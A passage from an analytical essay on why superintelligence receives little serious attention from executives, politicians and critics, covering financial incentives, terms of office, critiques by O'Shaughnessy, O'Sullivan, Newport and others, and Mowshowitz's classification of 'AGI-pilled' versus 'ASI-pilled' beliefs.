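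The motives behind executives' public statements are inferred, since an executive who expects superintelligence soon would say much the same things as one who only wants to raise money. Executives may also have a reason to play down superintelligence in front of other audiences. Mowshowitz thinks Altman's assurances that life will not change much after the singularity are meant to comfort people and are not a coherent prediction.

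Companies had financial reasons to talk about both AGI and superintelligence. From 2019 to April 2026, OpenAI's contract made AGI the important threshold, while promising something greater helped companies raise money and recruit. These incentives may help to explain which word a company used in a given year, but they can't explain why superintelligence would get less attention overall. Since 2025, the incentive to talk about superintelligence has probably been the stronger one.

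### Terms of office

A politician's incentive to prepare for advanced AI depends heavily on which forecast she believes. Politicians are often said to ignore superintelligence because it will arrive after they have left office. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives 2050 as its median date for AGI, and a US senator elected in November 2026 would have to win three more elections to still be in office then. On the AI Futures Project's dates, AI that matches top experts could arrive during that senator's first year.

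The idea that short terms make politicians focus on the present is conjecture, and it doesn't fit well with what governments did in 2023. O'Shaughnessy describes voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI developers, which applied only to models more powerful than any that existed. Politicians who cared only about the present would have started with the chatbots already on sale. But rules for hypothetical systems cost companies almost nothing when they are agreed, while rules for existing products meet opposition immediately. Short terms may therefore encourage speeches about superintelligence and discourage expensive preparation for it. Researchers could test this by comparing how often senators, who serve six years, and representatives, who serve two, mention superintelligence, and how much money and what legal powers each group proposes.

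### The critics' case

Several critics make the opposite complaint, that superintelligence gets too much attention. O'Shaughnessy argued in 2023 that the idea rested on doubtful assumptions. More data and computing power might stop producing better AI, just as many trends in machine learning had ended, and text or money might run out. Success at some tasks might not lead to general intelligence. He advised leaders to ask whether the subject was taking resources from existing problems, being used to justify costly policies, or shutting people out of the debate.

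O'Shaughnessy's best example of the first danger is Altman's testimony to Congress. Altman proposed licences for future AI, "not for what these models are capable of today", and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright, which mattered to his company's profits at the time. O'Shaughnessy's examples of policies that could do harm are harsher restrictions on selling chips to China, which could raise tensions between the two countries, and licences for training, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. He also worried that treating AI as a national security matter would move decisions into bodies such as the G7 and the National Security Council, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have no seat.

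O'Sullivan goes further and calls talk of superintelligence a strategy for power. He argues that companies make themselves look indispensable by warning of a catastrophe that they say only they can prevent, and can then treat ordinary regulation as trivial. Meanwhile, he writes, Amazon uses handheld devices to dictate warehouse workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks, and hundreds of thousands of people, mostly in poorer countries, look at violent and abusive material all day so that AI can learn to filter it. He thinks these problems need politics rather than more intelligence, and that they seem small only when compared with the end of the world. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), by an Oxford economist, argues more mildly that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks.

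O'Sullivan also objects to treating human-level AI as inevitable. For decades, he says, people have promised it in about twenty years, which is soon enough to attract investment and late enough to avoid accountability. When governments and researchers act on the prediction, they help make it come true, and other kinds of AI lose funding. He grants, however, that abstract work on superintelligence clarified some questions about control.

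Hanna and Bender mainly criticize AGI. They call it a vague term that people define to suit themselves, and cite the $100 billion clause as one example. They argue that belief in AGI lets officials hope that software will solve homelessness and executives say that AI will make up for its own carbon emissions. They also think this belief helped a ten-year ban on state AI laws pass the House of Representatives in 2025. On their view, talking about superintelligence instead of AGI would only replace one myth with a bigger one.

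In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a long interview, explained why superintelligence would be fatal but never how anyone would build it. Newport compares this to lecturing biologists on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without first explaining how to clone one. The usual explanation is that a slightly smarter AI will build a smarter one. Newport calls this a sleight of hand, and wrote that the best coding models at the time struggled to produce anything beyond basic demonstrations. He suspects that people who had spent years asking what would happen if superintelligence arrived began to assume it would, simply because ChatGPT had impressed them.

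These critics and the people who think superintelligence is neglected may both be right, because superintelligence can dominate speeches and fundraising while very few people study it carefully.

### The reply, and the events of 2026

A safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models answered him in the comments on his essay. The researcher argued that human brains work by some method, and that machines could use the same method faster. Nobody can be confident that this will take more than twenty years, the researcher wrote, and people routinely plan that far ahead for pensions and bridges. They also move a heater away from curtains without waiting for proof that it will start a fire. The researcher added that if thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, it would be sensible to give a lecture on fences to contain it. Another reader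 replied that a physical process can still be extremely hard to copy, and that experts had been wrong about how soon self-driving cars would be common.

Newport's argument has weakened the most since then. AI now does much of the programming at leading AI companies, and METR's study of Anthropic measured the feedback he dismissed as rhetoric. He reasonably demanded an explanation, and a partial one now exists, though nobody knows whether the feedback will keep growing.

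O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts are also less convincing now. The trend he expected to falter has continued for three more years. He wrote that human ingenuity lay behind the scientific discoveries credited to AI, but that is hard to say of the Unique Games proof and its strange new code. Models can still be unreliable on simple questions, as he said, though much less so than in 2023.

O'Sullivan's point about a date that is always twenty years away no longer applies to the most prominent forecasts, some of which now put AI that equals top experts one to three years away. Such forecasts can still be wrong, but forecasters can soon be held to dates that close. He also wrote that the race between companies ruled out any real pause. Since then, Anthropic has delayed a training run, and many of the people most worried about superintelligence want to ban it, which would hardly serve the companies.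 But the delay was short and will probably make little difference, so his doubts about voluntary restraint seem justified.

The criticism of vague language has become stronger. Trump's decision to rename all AI is an even better example of the problem than a contract that defined intelligence by profit. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes Trump telling the UN that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins", and argues that such language misdirects both public concern and the law. Altman also concedes part of the critics' case about power in his principles, where he names control by a handful of companies as the outcome to avoid.

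Whether superintelligence takes attention away from present harms is still an open question. Sinha says that safety concerns "completely hijacked" the debate in September 2026, as they seem to at least once a year. But one of the causes he names was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, so the concern was not purely hypothetical. To show that attention was diverted, we would need evidence that a legislature dropped a bill on, say, workplace surveillance because it was busy with superintelligence, or that a funder moved money from present harms to superintelligence. O'Shaughnessy and O'Sullivan show where governments put their effort, but not what they would have done otherwise.

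The two sides also want some of the same laws. Mowshowitz thinks almost everything governments are seriously considering, including safety testing, audits, transparency and liability, is worth doing even if AI never goes far beyond AGI. O'Sullivan wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and he wants international limits on the most dangerous research. An inspector with the power to examine an AI company's systems could check them for bias as well as for signs that they might escape control.

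### A failure of imagination

Some people may accept the idea of AGI but never think about what comes next. In his 2014 book, Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI believed human-level machines were close but mostly did not consider anything more capable, as if imagining human-level machines had exhausted their "speculation muscle".

The record partly supports Nick Bostrom's claim that the pioneers of AI mostly didn't consider machines smarter than people. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that machines would match human intelligence "in a visible future", and later that he wasn't convinced it would be difficult to keep their goals in line with ours. I. J. Good complained in 1965 that people seldom discussed the intelligence explosion outside science fiction. But Good was an exception, as was Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control. The 1955 proposal for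 the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field also included a plan to make machines "improve themselves". Bostrom's claim is therefore fair as a description of most pioneers, but his remark that imagining human-level machines had exhausted their "speculation muscle" is a joke about their psychology, not a finding.

Mowshowitz describes a similar division today, using "pilled", internet slang for convinced. An "AI-pilled" person accepts what AI can already do. An "AGI-pilled" person also expects it to do most digital work, with large effects on jobs and security. An "ASI-pilled" person expects AI to do almost everything better than people within our lifetimes. He thinks you can recognize someone who is only AGI-pilled by their belief that daily life will go on much as before, the way life in 2026 still resembles life in 1926.

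He gives several reasons why people stop there. Some expect chip shortages or slow experiments to hold AI back. Some think little is left to discover, or that being cleverer than a clever human brings few extra benefits. Others reject accelerating progress because it sounds like science fiction. He also thinks people confuse the existence of a limit with being close to it. One commentator said that no amount of AI could turn lead into gold. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that this is entirely feasible, and Mowshowitz adds that people already did it in 2025, though at a prohibitive cost.

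A reader of Mowshowitz's essay suggested that intelligence might be like roundness, which can always increase but soon stops making a practical difference. Someone who holds that view hasn't failed to imagine superintelligence, but has thought about it and decided that it matters less than others suppose. Mowshowitz calls the AGI-only position wrong but reasonable. He is classifying the beliefs of people he disagrees with, and he doesn't count how many hold each one.

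The survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013 is some evidence against the simplest version. The typical expert who replied could imagine superintelligence when asked, and thought it would probably follow human-level machines within thirty years, though not within two.

An experiment could separate these explanations. It would recruit several hundred officials and researchers who expect AGI within ten years. Half of them, chosen at random, would read a page about what AI might do after AGI, and the rest would read a page about AGI itself. A month later, everyone would list the five developments for which governments most need to prepare. If people overlook superintelligence because they haven't imagined what could follow AGI, the first group should mention it far more often. If they have considered it and expect bottlenecks, the page should make little difference. To test whether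 stigma still matters, half of each group would answer anonymously. If it does, they should mention superintelligence more often than those who can be identified.

Mowshowitz proposes a slower test, in which people who stop at AGI write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do. If AI then does it and they change their minds, their doubts were about evidence, but if they choose a harder task and carry on as before, their doubts had another cause. He says a long period of clearly diminishing returns would move him towards the AGI-only view, especially if he could use last year's model without feeling he had fallen behind.
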